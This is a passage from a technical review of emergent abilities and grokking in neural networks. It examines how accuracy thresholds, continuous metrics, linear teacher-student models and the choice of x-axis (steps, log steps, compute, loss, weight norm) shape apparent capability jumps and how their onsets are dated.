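| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.06 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.15 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 |

Run A takes a hundred times as long to reach its first correct checkpoint, because the model keeps assigning a high probability to one wrong option. Unlike the delay caused by a long answer, this delay can't be calculated from the probability of the correct answer.

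Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured how much competition between the answer options matters on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using models and checkpoints from five families. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the score and training compute within a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when the score was the log probability of the correct option. Only 40% did after the probabilities were rescaled to sum to one across the available options. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further. The other benchmarks showed similar patterns.

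As compute increased, the probability on the wrong options typically rose along with the probability on the correct one. One plausible reason is that models learn to favour the kind of answer a question calls for before they learn to favour the correct one. But for the same probability on the correct option, the probability on the wrong ones could vary by several orders of magnitude. These differences don't cancel out across a large test, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change an answer from right to wrong. To predict accuracy, a researcher would need to track how the probability on each wrong option changes with compute for each question, and Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues leave open whether anyone can extrapolate such trends reliably.

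A continuous metric can still be hard to predict. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's shares and the ideal answer, which gives 1 to the correct option and 0 to the rest. Lower is better. In the example where the correct option has a probability of 0.4, the score is 0.48 when the wrong options split the remainder evenly and 0.72 when one of them takes all of it. The score changes gradually, but it still depends on the wrong options, and switching to it from the rescaled shares barely changed the correlations with compute.

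### Three tests from 2023

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested their explanation in three ways, using models now several generations old. They started with arithmetic in the GPT-3 family, where Wei and colleagues had reported a jump. They had the four sizes then publicly available, from 350 million to 175 billion weights, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in the prompt. When the correct answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy stayed low and then jumped. They also scored the same outputs by token edit distance, and those scores improved smoothly with size.

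They also generated more test questions to check whether the small models' accuracy was really zero. With the larger test set, every model scored above chance even on exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the answer got longer, as p^L implies, while edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length. Only the metric changed between the two scorings, which is good evidence that it produced these particular jumps. The evidence that the underlying improvement had no jump of its own is weaker, because the four model sizes span a factor of 500 and a jump could easily have occurred between neighbouring sizes.

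In their second test, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo looked for jumps across 39 BIG-bench metrics. Using the breakthroughness score, they found possible jumps under at most five. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, jumps appeared under only four metrics, and exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The 92% would mean less if most BIG-bench tasks used those two metrics anyway, so the follow-up is more informative. When they used the Brier score to rescore tasks on which the LaMDA models had jumped under multiple-choice grading, the jumps disappeared.

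They also warn that a few jumps will appear by chance. At least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten model families give some 88,000 combinations in which to look for one (the paper says around a million).

For the third test, they set out to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt new abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, the score jumped for some cutoffs. They got similar results from a network that recognised handwritten digits, and from transformers that labelled handwritten characters and got credit only when every character in a sequence was right. These experiments show that a threshold is enough to produce a jump, but not that a threshold produced any particular jump in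 a language model.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo softened their conclusion before publication. Their May 2023 preprint says the choice of metric is "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the conference version says it is "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions say the results don't rule out real emergence. The more cautious conclusion has held up better. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* accepts that metrics explain some reported jumps, but cites others that appear under continuous metrics.

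### The dispute over the right metric

On his website, Schaeffer says the lesson is to prefer continuous metrics wherever possible. The main reply is that users often need the whole answer to be right. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 and wants 38. Being close does not make 37 more useful to that user. Wei adds that any rule for partial credit would be arbitrary.

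Edit distance doesn't measure how far a number is from the correct answer. The sum of 100 and 278 is 378, and the outputs 376 and 978 each have one wrong digit. If each digit is a token, they have the same edit distance, although one is off by 2 and the other by 600. A score that looks continuous can also contain a threshold. BLEU, a common score for machine translation, compares runs of one to four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the match rates, so a text with no matching four-word run scores zero. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo point out that a perfect three-word output therefore gets a BLEU score of 0.

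Wei's reply is a sound defence of exact match as a measure of usefulness. In the invented run, a user who needs all twenty tokens to be correct gains almost nothing at step 10,000, even though per-token accuracy has risen, but benefits greatly after step 100,000. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo partly agree. They accept that the best metric may depend on human preferences, and they know of no study of whether people's judgments have thresholds of this kind.

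The importance of exact match to users doesn't show that the model learned suddenly, because a gradual improvement in per-token accuracy produces the same late rise in usefulness. It also doesn't give the capability a single onset. Someone who needs five correct tokens would date the model's skill to step 59,700, while someone who needs twenty would date it to step 862,000, and both would be right about their own task. Anyone who reports an onset therefore has to state the answer length and the grading rule.

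There is a separate disagreement about prediction. Wei accepted that a smooth metric would be very valuable if it could forecast exact match, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), the computer scientist Tianshi Li objected that the mirage paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, and said that in that sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

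In the invented run, exact match on twenty tokens is effectively zero at steps 2,000 and 4,000, with no sign of the later onset. Per-token error falls from 0.71 to 0.50 between those steps, and extending that trend correctly predicts the onset at step 862,000. But if the researcher estimates the exponent as −0.45 instead of −0.5, an easy mistake with noisy data, the forecast from step 4,000 becomes 1.57 million steps, almost twice the true figure. A real forecast would also have to assume that the trend continues and that the dependence between errors doesn't change.

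Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, explains why the difficulty may persist even when every part of a skill improves smoothly. He compares the model to an athlete in training, whose jump height increases gradually while her chance of clearing a one-metre hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks resemble a row of such hurdles, because a chain of reasoning can fail at any step. In an addition problem, each digit is a step that a researcher can grade. But if no model has yet solved a task, researchers may not know how to divide it into steps that improve predictably, and then they have no p to measure or extrapolate. This matters for safety tests because many dangerous tasks also have several steps.

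In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) thinks the debate over metrics misses the point. He considers an ability emergent if it arises from the interaction of many simple parts and can't be reduced to what any one of them does. Such an ability could still develop gradually, so his argument leaves the question of timing open.

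## Delayed generalization as an effect of the accuracy threshold

Grokking experiments usually use the same metric for training and test examples, so it isn't obvious how the metric could make test accuracy rise thousands of steps after training accuracy. *Grokking in Linear Estimators* (Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai, 2023) shows one way this can happen, using a model simple enough to calculate the whole training run in advance.

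### A linear student and its teacher

The model consists of a teacher and a student. Both take a list of d numbers, multiply each number by a weight and add up the results. The teacher's weights T stay fixed, while the student's weights S start at random. Gradient descent adjusts S to reduce the average squared difference between the student's and the teacher's outputs on N random inputs.

To turn this into a right-or-wrong task, Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff ε. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance equal to the loss L, so

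accuracy = Erf( √(ε / 2L) )

Accuracy therefore depends only on the ratio of the loss to the cutoff ε. Accuracy is 8% when the loss is 100ε, 25% at 10ε, 68% at ε and 95% at ε/4. The formula applies to both training and test data, each with its own loss.

The two losses differ because the training examples cover some directions in the space of inputs better than others. Let ν be the average squared size of the training inputs along one direction. Its average over all directions is 1. With learning rate η, the student's error along that direction shrinks as exp(−2ηνt), which gives

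training loss ≈ average of ν · exp(−4ηνt)

test loss ≈ average of exp(−4ηνt)

where both averages run over all directions. In a poorly covered direction, ν is small and the student learns slowly. The training loss gives the remaining error there little weight, but the test loss counts it in full. It also follows from these formulas that the test loss falls at a rate of 4η times the training loss. Once the student fits its training examples, it has very little signal left for correcting its other errors.

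How unevenly the examples cover the directions depends on λ = d/N, the number of input dimensions divided by the number of training examples. When d and N are large, the values of ν lie between (1−√λ)² and (1+√λ)². That is 0.47 to 1.73 for λ = 0.1, and 0.0026 to 3.80 for λ = 0.9. With λ = 0.9, η = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the run goes roughly as follows:

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
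| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 10,600 | 0.00001 | 0.0022 | 100% | 50% |
| 22,900 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

By step 2,400 the test loss has fallen by 98%, but test accuracy is only 17%. The test loss keeps falling smoothly, and nothing changes in the student when it passes the cutoff. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy". But the gap between the two losses is real. At step 2,400 the test loss is almost 90 times the training loss, and the cutoff turns that gap into a long delay between the two accuracy curves.

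### The length of the delay

Levi and colleagues measure the delay from the step where training accuracy reaches 95% to the step where test accuracy does, which means the steps at which each loss reaches ε/4. Late in training, the most poorly covered directions dominate both losses. Apart from a slowly changing factor, both then fall as

exp(−4η(1−√λ)²t)

and the training loss is about (1−√λ)² times the test loss. When the training loss reaches ε/4, the test loss still has to shrink by a factor of 1/(1−√λ)². Dividing the logarithm of that factor by the rate of decay gives

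delay ≈ log(1/(1−√λ)²) / (4η(1−√λ)²) = log(1/(1−√λ)) / (2η(1−√λ)²)

At η = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, this is 0.380/0.00935, or about 41 steps. At λ = 0.9, it is 2.97/0.0000527, or about 56,000 steps. Most of the difference comes from the denominator, because the student learns the worst-covered direction 178 times more slowly at λ = 0.9.

The formula assumes a learning rate small enough for training to be nearly continuous, large d and N, and no weight decay. It also needs λ < 1, ηt much larger than √λ, and a cutoff ε close to zero. The last condition matters in practice. The late-time formulas for the two losses give these delays, in steps, at η = 0.01:

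| λ | ε = 10⁻³ | ε = 10⁻¹⁰ | Limit as ε goes to zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 23 | 34 | 41 |
| 0.9 | 20,500 | 50,000 | 56,000 |

Levi and colleagues used ε = 10⁻³ in their main experiments, where the limiting formula overstates the delay by a factor of about two to three. Their full calculation is much more accurate, and it matched the measured losses of students with 1,000 inputs without any fitted constants.

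When λ is above 1, the student has more weights than examples, so the data don't cover some directions and the student never learns them. The test loss therefore can't fall below (1 − 1/λ) times its starting value. At λ = 1.5 it levels off at a third of that value, and without weight decay test accuracy never catches up with training accuracy.

### Larger initial weights act like a smaller cutoff

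Researchers can bring on grokking by starting a network with larger weights, as Liu, Michaud and Tegmark did in *Omnigrok*. In the linear model, this has the same effect as a stricter cutoff. If the student starts with weights α times as large, its initial error is αS − T, and the average square of this is (1+α²)/2 times what it was. Because the equations are linear, both losses are larger by this factor at every later step. Accuracy depends only on ε/L, so both accuracy curves are the same as if the weights had stayed at their original size and the cutoff had been

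ε′ = 2ε / (1+α²)

Starting with weights ten times as large multiplies both losses by 50.5, which is equivalent to lowering ε from 10⁻³ to 2·10⁻⁵. At λ = 0.9 and η = 0.01, this lengthens the delay from about 20,500 steps to about 36,000. When ε is already very small, larger initial weights postpone both onsets by nearly the same amount, so the delay hardly changes.

The delay also depends on the number of outputs. At λ = 0.9, it is longest with about 50 outputs. With a very large number, Levi and colleagues find no grokking, because almost every prediction passes the cutoff soon after training starts.

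### A delay in the loss itself

A linear model can also generalize late as measured by loss alone. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, prove this for a model with more weights than examples, trained with weight decay. Gradient descent quickly corrects the weights along the directions that the data cover. Along the other directions, the random initial weights keep the test loss high until weight decay shrinks them.

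The delay grows in proportion to 1/(weight decay). In one of Xu and colleagues' settings, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴, their bound implies that the test loss needs at least about 12,000 steps to reach 0.01. With a tenth of the weight decay, it needs at least 120,000 steps. This delay is in the loss itself, so it doesn't come from grading predictions as right or wrong. The loss doesn't jump either. In the simplest case, where the teacher always outputs zero, Xu and colleagues show that the test loss falls at a steady exponential rate.

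Researchers disagree about whether models need weight decay to grok regression tasks. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) argues that they do, while *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (2023) gives polynomial regression as an example where weight decay isn't always necessary. Levi and colleagues' model groks without weight decay, but only when the cutoff turns regression into a right-or-wrong task.

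### Progress inside the network before the jump

In modular arithmetic, the test loss itself stays flat and then drops, so the accuracy threshold can't be the whole explanation. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained on addition modulo 113 represent numbers as rotations around a circle, at five key frequencies. Nanda and colleagues built two measures of progress from this finding:

- Restricted loss keeps only the parts of the output that vary at the key frequencies, and measures how well the network does with those alone.
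- Excluded loss removes those parts and measures how well the network does on its training examples without them.

The network memorized its training examples in the first 1,400 passes through the data. From then until pass 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose. The network was coming to rely on the rotations even for sums it had already memorized. Test loss dropped suddenly only between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution. A researcher who used test loss to date the capability would therefore place it at this removal, thousands of passes after the rotation-based solution began to form.

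The finished network depends on the rotations. When Nanda and colleagues removed the corresponding directions from its neurons' activity, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested the metric explanation more directly. They used an algorithm that isn't a neural network and that learns in rounds. In each round it fits the training data exactly, finds which combinations of inputs most affect the fitted function's output, and gives those combinations more weight in the next round. On arithmetic modulo 61, test accuracy and test loss barely moved for the first eight rounds, then changed sharply. Averaging the loss over 61 possible answers could have hidden an improvement on the correct one, so they also plotted the loss for the correct answer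 alone, which was flat over the same rounds.

Meanwhile, the table of input weightings was steadily developing a striped pattern. When Mallinar and colleagues gave standard methods random tables with this pattern, those methods learned modular arithmetic easily, which is good evidence that the pattern makes the task solvable. The training loss was zero in every round. In the linear model, the test loss can't change when the training loss is zero, so Levi and colleagues' mechanism can't explain this jump.

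Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied sparse parity, in which the answer depends on whether a few secret positions in a string of 1s and −1s contain an even or odd number of −1s. If there are three secret positions, a rule based on only two of them does no better than chance, so partial knowledge doesn't lower even a continuous loss. In most of their networks, loss and accuracy both stayed flat for a long time and then improved quickly. They also proved that, for an idealized network, the share of training time spent with an error above 49% (guessing gives 50%) approaches 100% as the strings get longer.

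The network appears to have made gradual progress during the plateau rather than searching at random. Random search would find the answer early in some runs, but in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw no success near the start. The largest change in any weight since the start of training also grew steadily during the plateau. Most of these runs used fresh examples at every step, so there was no gap between training and test performance. With a small fixed training set and weight decay, the same task produced grokking.

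A rising internal measure doesn't by itself show that a model is building a new mechanism. The linear student's weights also move steadily closer to the teacher's, though it does the same kind of calculation throughout. The evidence is stronger in modular addition because the test loss was flat and removing the rotations increasingly affected the network's answers as training went on. Finding such measures takes a lot of manual work, and those of Nanda and colleagues apply only to small networks on one task. They also can't predict when the jump will come.

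### Which explanation fits which case

The threshold explanation fits models that already have the features they need and only have to reweight them. This includes the teacher-student experiment in *Omnigrok*, which used the same kind of cutoff. Levi and colleagues' predictions also matched a network with a hidden layer of 200 nonlinear units, in a setting where they expect wide networks to behave almost linearly. For modular arithmetic and sparse parity, the better explanation is that the model gradually builds new features that don't show up in the test loss at first.

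The shape of the accuracy curve doesn't reliably show which explanation applies. Miller and colleagues, who fitted S-curves to accuracy, suggest that if such curves were universal, they might point to a threshold. But their own parity network also followed an S-curve, and Barak and colleagues found hidden progress on parity. The test loss is more informative. If it falls steadily while test accuracy is still low, a threshold could explain the late rise. If it stays flat, something else must be keeping performance low.

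Some cases fit neither explanation well. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) trained a linear model on two examples, each with one useful input and three misleading ones. The model started with almost all its weight on the misleading inputs, and an output counted as correct if it had the right sign. Test accuracy was well below training accuracy from about pass 20 to pass 1,000 and had nearly caught up by pass 2,000. The model had all its features from the start, so it didn't build new ones, but it did have to shift its reliance from the misleading inputs to the useful one, and it didn't grok without weight decay.

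## What changes when the x-axis changes

Changing the x-axis moves the points horizontally without changing their scores. Under some rules for dating a capability's onset, this can shift the onset by thousands of steps. But with a fixed score threshold, the onset falls at the same checkpoint on any x-axis that increases throughout training.

### The axes in use

In this table, B is the number of tokens in a batch, N is the number of weights in the model, ηₛ is the learning rate at step s, and Wₛ is the full set of weights after step s.

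| X-axis | Value at step t | What it measures | Can it reverse? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steps | t | Updates made | No |
| Log steps | log t | Proportional growth in updates | No |
| Tokens seen | B · t | Text processed | No |
| Compute | about 6 · N · B · t | Arithmetic operations | No |
| Summed learning rate | η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₜ | Movement the schedule allows | No |
| Loss | L(t) | Average prediction error | Yes |
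| Weight norm | ‖Wₜ‖ | Distance of the weights from zero | Yes |
| Distance from initialization | ‖Wₜ − W₀‖ | Net movement of the weights | Yes |
| Path length | sum of ‖Wₛ − Wₛ₋₁‖ up to t | Total movement of the weights | No |

The factor of 6 operations per weight per token is a common estimate, which Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, also use.

Within one run at a constant batch size, steps, tokens and compute are the same axis in different units. Between runs, the choice of axis can change which model acquires a skill first. Suppose a model with 1 billion weights acquires a skill after 100 billion tokens, and a model with 4 billion weights acquires it after 50 billion. The larger model is first by tokens, but the smaller one is first by compute, because it used 6·10²⁰ operations and the larger one used 1.2·10²¹. Grokking experiments show a similar reversal,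 with wider networks needing fewer steps but more compute. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn that step counts also depend on the batch size and the size of the training set, so a step count means little without them.

The last three axes track the weights. If a network's two weights start at (3, 4), move to (3, 0) and then return, their norm goes from 5 to 3 to 5. Their distance from initialization goes from 0 to 4 to 0, and their path length goes from 0 to 4 to 8.

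Path length is hard to measure from saved checkpoints, because the straight-line distance between two checkpoints leaves out any detours. If a network makes 100 updates of equal length, each at right angles to all the others, the path is ten times as long as the straight line. Chen and colleagues had only checkpoints for their BERT runs and describe their path length as an approximation.

### What stays the same on a rising axis

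If the new x-axis, u(t), increases at every training step t, each value of u corresponds to exactly one step and events keep their order. Flat stretches of the curve stay flat, and the same checkpoint is still the first to reach a given score, though its x-value changes from t to u(t).

The distance between two events becomes u(t₂) − u(t₁), and the slope becomes

slope on the new axis = f′(t) / u′(t)

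where the primes mean the rate of change per step. Wherever u changes slowly, the curve looks steeper. The steepest point is where this ratio is largest, which can be far from where f′(t) is largest.

As an example, take the invented score

f(t) = t² / (t₀² + t²), with t₀ = 10,000

Suppose a model's score after t training steps is f(t) = t²/(t₀² + t²), with t₀ = 10,000. The score starts at 0, reaches 50% at step 10,000 and approaches 100%. On a linear axis, the curve's slope is 2t·t₀²/(t₀² + t²)², which is largest at t₀/√3, or about step 5,800, where the score is 25%. A natural-log axis plots the score against u = ln t. Since u′(t) = 1/t, the slope on that axis is t·f′(t) = 2f(1 − f), which is largest at step 10,000, where the score is 50%.

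The table adds two axes, the square root and the square of the step count. Distance from initialization grows roughly as the square root of the step count if the updates point in random directions. The summed learning rate grows as the square of the step count during warm-up, the opening phase in which many schedules raise the learning rate linearly from zero.

| X-axis | Score reaches 50% | Steepest point | Score at steepest point | Sharpest upward bend |
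| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| t² | step 10,000 | step 0 | 0% | none |
| t | step 10,000 | step 5,800 | 25% | start of training |
| √t | step 10,000 | step 7,700 | 38% | step 3,200 |
| log t | step 10,000 | step 10,000 | 50% | step 5,200 |

The last column gives the break point for very closely spaced checkpoints. When gains are compared over equal distances along the x-axis, the break point is at the start of training on a linear axis and at step 5,200 on a log axis. On the t² axis the curve has no take-off, because it rises fastest at the beginning and flattens from then on. An onset defined as a break point or steepest point therefore needs its x-axis stated, but one defined by a fixed score doesn't, as long as the x-axis value keeps increasing during training.

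### Log steps against linear steps

A log axis gives equal width to equal ratios, so the stretch from step 1,000 to 2,000 is as wide as the one from 100,000 to 200,000, although the second contains a hundred times as many updates. This can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose accuracy rises at a constant rate from 0 to 100% over 100,000 steps. On a log axis starting at step 1, the first 10,000 steps take up four-fifths of the width, but accuracy rises only 10 percentage points over them. The other 90 points appear in the last fifth.

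A 2023 article on the news and commentary site Mind Matters objects to using a log axis in graphs of emergence with model size. The same relation between size and accuracy showed diminishing returns on a linear axis and escalating gains on a log axis, and the article calls the escalation a visual illusion. The example curve shows the same effect between steps 5,800 and 10,000, where it flattens on a linear axis but steepens on a log axis.

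Wei replies that his best-known jump, in arithmetic between GPT-3 models of about 7 and 13 billion weights, is still visible on a linear axis. He also defends the log axis as the natural choice for models whose sizes grow by multiples. The linear axis makes the arithmetic jump look sharper, because the gap between 7 and 13 billion takes up about 3% of a linear axis running to 175 billion and 10% of a log axis running from 350 million to 175 billion. A log axis also can't produce a flat stretch at chance level, since a flat stretch is flat on both axes.

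A log axis makes a rise look more gradual if it comes early in the plotted run and sharper if it comes late. The example score goes from 10% to 90% between steps 3,333 and 30,000. In a plot that ends at step 30,000, the rise covers 89% of a linear axis but only 21% of a log axis starting at step 1. In a plot that ends at step 1,000,000, it covers 2.7% of the linear axis and 16% of the log axis. For a run of T steps plotted from step 1, the log axis stretches everything before about step T/ln(T) and compresses everything after it. For Pythia's 143,000 steps, that step is about 12,000.

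A log axis cannot show step 0, so its starting point is also a choice. Starting the million-step plot at step 1,000 instead of step 1 doubles the width of the rise to 32% of the axis.

A log axis is useful for other reasons. Viering and Loog point out that a linear one can hide small but real gains, and that a power law becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. A log axis also simplifies the effect of answer length. The Stanford lecture slides *Emergent abilities* (2026) rewrite the exact-match formula of Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo as

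accuracy = exp(−A · e^(−αx))

where x is the logarithm of model size and α is the exponent of the power law for the loss, without its minus sign. A longer answer raises A, which slides the whole curve to the right without changing its shape. The climb from 5% to 95% always takes the same multiple of the starting size, 58^(1/α), whatever the answer length. On a linear axis, the same change makes the climb longer in proportion to the delay.

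The slides use A = 10,000 and α = 10 to show how abrupt the curve can be. With these values, the climb takes only a 1.5-fold increase in model size. But α = 10 means that doubling the model's size cuts its loss by a factor of about 1,000, which is far more than in any language model. With α = 0.5, the climb takes a 3,400-fold increase.

The steepness of a curve depends so much on the x-axis that it is weak evidence of a phase transition, physicists' term for an abrupt change of state such as freezing. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reserves the term for cases where a measured quantity separates the two states and changes more sharply as the network, data or compute grows. It recommends using a quantity tied to the model's internal mechanism, because a change seen only in test accuracy may be due to the test itself.

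### When the optimizer takes longer steps

A training step counts as one update no matter how far it moves the weights. If the optimizer starts taking longer steps partway through a run, the model can learn more per step without any change in how it learns. Chen and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for sudden jumps, since longer steps would compress "the timescale of learning".

Suppose the score depends only on the summed learning rate, and call it g. Then

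gain per step = (learning rate at that step) × (gain in g per unit of summed learning rate)

A run might use a learning rate of 0.0001 for 10,000 steps and then 0.001 for 1,000 steps. Summed over steps, the learning rate comes to 1 in each phase. If the score rises by 10 points per unit of summed learning rate, the model gains 10 points in the first 10,000 steps and another 10 in the next 1,000. The score suddenly starts rising ten times as fast when plotted against steps, but it follows a straight line when plotted against the summed learning rate.

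The assumption holds exactly for the linear student described earlier, whose loss formulas contain the learning rate and the step count only as a product. It fails when lowering the learning rate itself improves the model, as in the runs whose loss dropped sharply during a short final phase. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 10% of steps, that phase takes up about 5% of the summed axis, so the drop looks even steeper on that axis.

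In BERT's training, the learning rate had been declining steadily since step 10,000, well before the jump, so the schedule was an unlikely cause. But the length of an update also depends on the gradients and the optimizer, so Chen and colleagues plotted the scores against weight norm, distance from initialization and path length as well. The jump remained on all three.

If a jump vanishes on the path-length axis, the result is harder to interpret. The weights may be moving quickly because the network is reorganizing as it learns something new. The path-length axis would stretch out that period and smooth the jump, even though the change in the network was real.

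### When the axis turns back

If u(t) rises and then falls, the same value of u can correspond to two scores. Suppose the network in the example has a weight norm of 40 at step 1,000, 60 at step 10,000 and 40 again at step 20,000, when training stops. Its score is 1% at step 1,000 and 80% at step 20,000, both at a norm of 40. The smallest norm with a score of at least 50% is therefore 40, although the score first reached 50% at a norm of 60.

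The slope formula is also undefined at the turning point, where u′(t) is zero. The norm barely changes near its peak, so any improvement there appears as an almost vertical line, however many steps it took. Plots of grokking against weight norm can fold back this way. Joining the checkpoints in order and labelling some with their step numbers makes the fold visible.

Loss mostly falls during training, so a loss axis usually has high loss on the left. But the loss on individual batches also goes up and down from step to step, which makes a curve plotted against it double back in places. Averaging the loss, or measuring it on a fixed set of held-out text, removes most of these small reversals.

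### Loss as the x-axis

A plot of scores against loss compares two kinds of performance and doesn't show time. A loss axis is useful mainly because it lines up the curves for models of different sizes. When Du and colleagues plotted their checkpoints against compute instead, the three model sizes followed separate curves on most tasks.

On eight of Du and colleagues' twelve benchmarks, scores improved smoothly as loss fell, starting from the highest losses. The other four, the examination and mathematics tests, began to improve only when loss fell below about 2.2. Question format doesn't explain the difference, because RACE, a reading test, improved from the start even though it uses multiple-choice questions with worked examples, as MMLU does. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters more, since RACE supplies the passage that contains the answer and MMLU requires outside knowledge.

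They propose a matching change to the definition by Wei and colleagues, with loss in place of model size. An ability is then emergent if models with lower loss have it and models with higher loss lack it. With scores rescaled so that guessing gives zero,

score = F(L) if L < L*, and 0 otherwise

where L* is the threshold and F rises as the loss L falls. If the loss follows a power law in model size, L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, the ability appears at

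N = N₀ · (L* − L∞)^(−1/α)

so a threshold in loss implies a threshold in size when the amount of data is fixed.

The same conversion gives the number of tokens at which a single model reaches the threshold, but it magnifies small errors in the threshold. Suppose a run's loss is 2.0 + (D₀/D)^0.3 after D tokens. If the true threshold is 2.18 and a researcher reads it off the graph as 2.20, the model reaches the true threshold after 42% more tokens than predicted.

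#### Continuous metrics and the chance baseline

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and its Chinese counterpart with two continuous metrics to test whether right-or-wrong grading had caused the thresholds. The probability of the correct option began to improve at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had already been falling before that point, but it was still no better than the 0.75 that a model gets by giving all four options equal probability. This early fall need not reflect any knowledge of the questions, because a model that always puts all its probability on option A scores 1.5 and could reach 0.75 just by spreading its probability evenly.

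Du and colleagues use the same argument against the finding by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo that jumps vanished under the Brier score. They suspect that the published scores were divided by the number of options, because one score would otherwise be implausibly low for a small model. If so, chance level is 0.25 for two options, 0.19 for four and 0.16 for five, and only the largest model beat it. In Havlík's view, this shifts the question from whether a metric is continuous to whether the model has passed the task's baseline.

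A smooth curve can cross chance level without an abrupt change in slope. The MMLU result is stronger evidence of emergence because the probability of the correct option stayed near chance before it rose. But scores climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2, so the graph shows a change in slope more than a sudden jump.

The evidence for the threshold is also limited because only the three large runs crossed it. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on all four tasks. Results from the open LLaMA and Pythia models support the broader claim that models with equal loss score about equally, except for the largest LLaMA model early in its training. But they can't be used to test the threshold, because even the largest Pythia model is at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's intermediate checkpoints are not public.

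#### Later tests of the loss axis

*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) found a similar pattern in models of several sizes trained on a recall task. Larger models acquired the abilities after fewer training examples, but models of almost every size acquired one ability at a loss of about 0.065 and another at just above 0.1. In one test, the smallest model acquired the ability at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others.

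The widest test of whether equal loss means equal ability comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They used more than 6,000 checkpoints and related each model's loss on general text, Lₓ, to its loss on the correct answers of benchmark questions, L_y. A shifted power law fitted well:

L_y ≈ K · (Lₓ − Eₓ)^κ + E_y

where Eₓ and E_y are the lowest losses attainable and K and κ are fitted constants. Changing the training data moved the curve substantially. Model size, context length and optimizer settings had little or no effect, and a different tokenizer usually had only a small one. Even replacing the transformer with Mamba, an architecture that processes text in a quite different way, barely moved it.

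This result supports Du and colleagues' finding on alignment between models and extends it to more architectures, but it is weaker evidence about thresholds. The power law held even on ARC Challenge, where the Mamba models never beat chance. Du and colleagues would object that the loss on the correct answer can improve while the wrong answers become just as likely, so a smooth curve here doesn't rule out a threshold in the ability to choose the correct answer. On some benchmarks, the fit was also worst at high loss, which occurs early in training, when the first onsets would appear.

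By 2026, Lourie, Cho and colleagues were calling the alignment the "perplexity-capability correspondence" (perplexity is exp(loss)), and they assumed it for their own experiments with fixed training data.

Even if models with equal loss get equal scores, those scores may not follow a simple curve as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found that only 18 (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the rest, scores jumped, got worse, changed direction, were very noisy or showed no trend. Some of this irregularity came from the range of losses covered. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one group of models but a clearer one in another group whose losses were more spread out. For the same reason, a run with few checkpoints near the relevant loss could miss an onset.

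Comparing the loss of models trained on different data requires measuring it on the same text, and the choice of text can reverse the result. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two web-based collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation. When loss was measured on text from C4, the RedPajama models reached good scores at a higher loss than the C4 models. The order reversed when loss was measured on code in 100 programming languages, probably because RedPajama includes source code and C4 mostly excludes it. The RedPajama models would then have a lower loss on code without being any better at conversation.

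## Weight norm as the x-axis in delayed generalization

Two grokking runs that differ only in weight decay can start to generalize thousands of steps apart. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues proposed that such runs look much more alike when plotted against weight norm, because networks tend to generalize once their weights have shrunk to a certain size. Experiments from 2026 support this for networks whose norm is free to change during training, but also show that a network can generalize while its norm stays fixed.

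### Where the idea comes from

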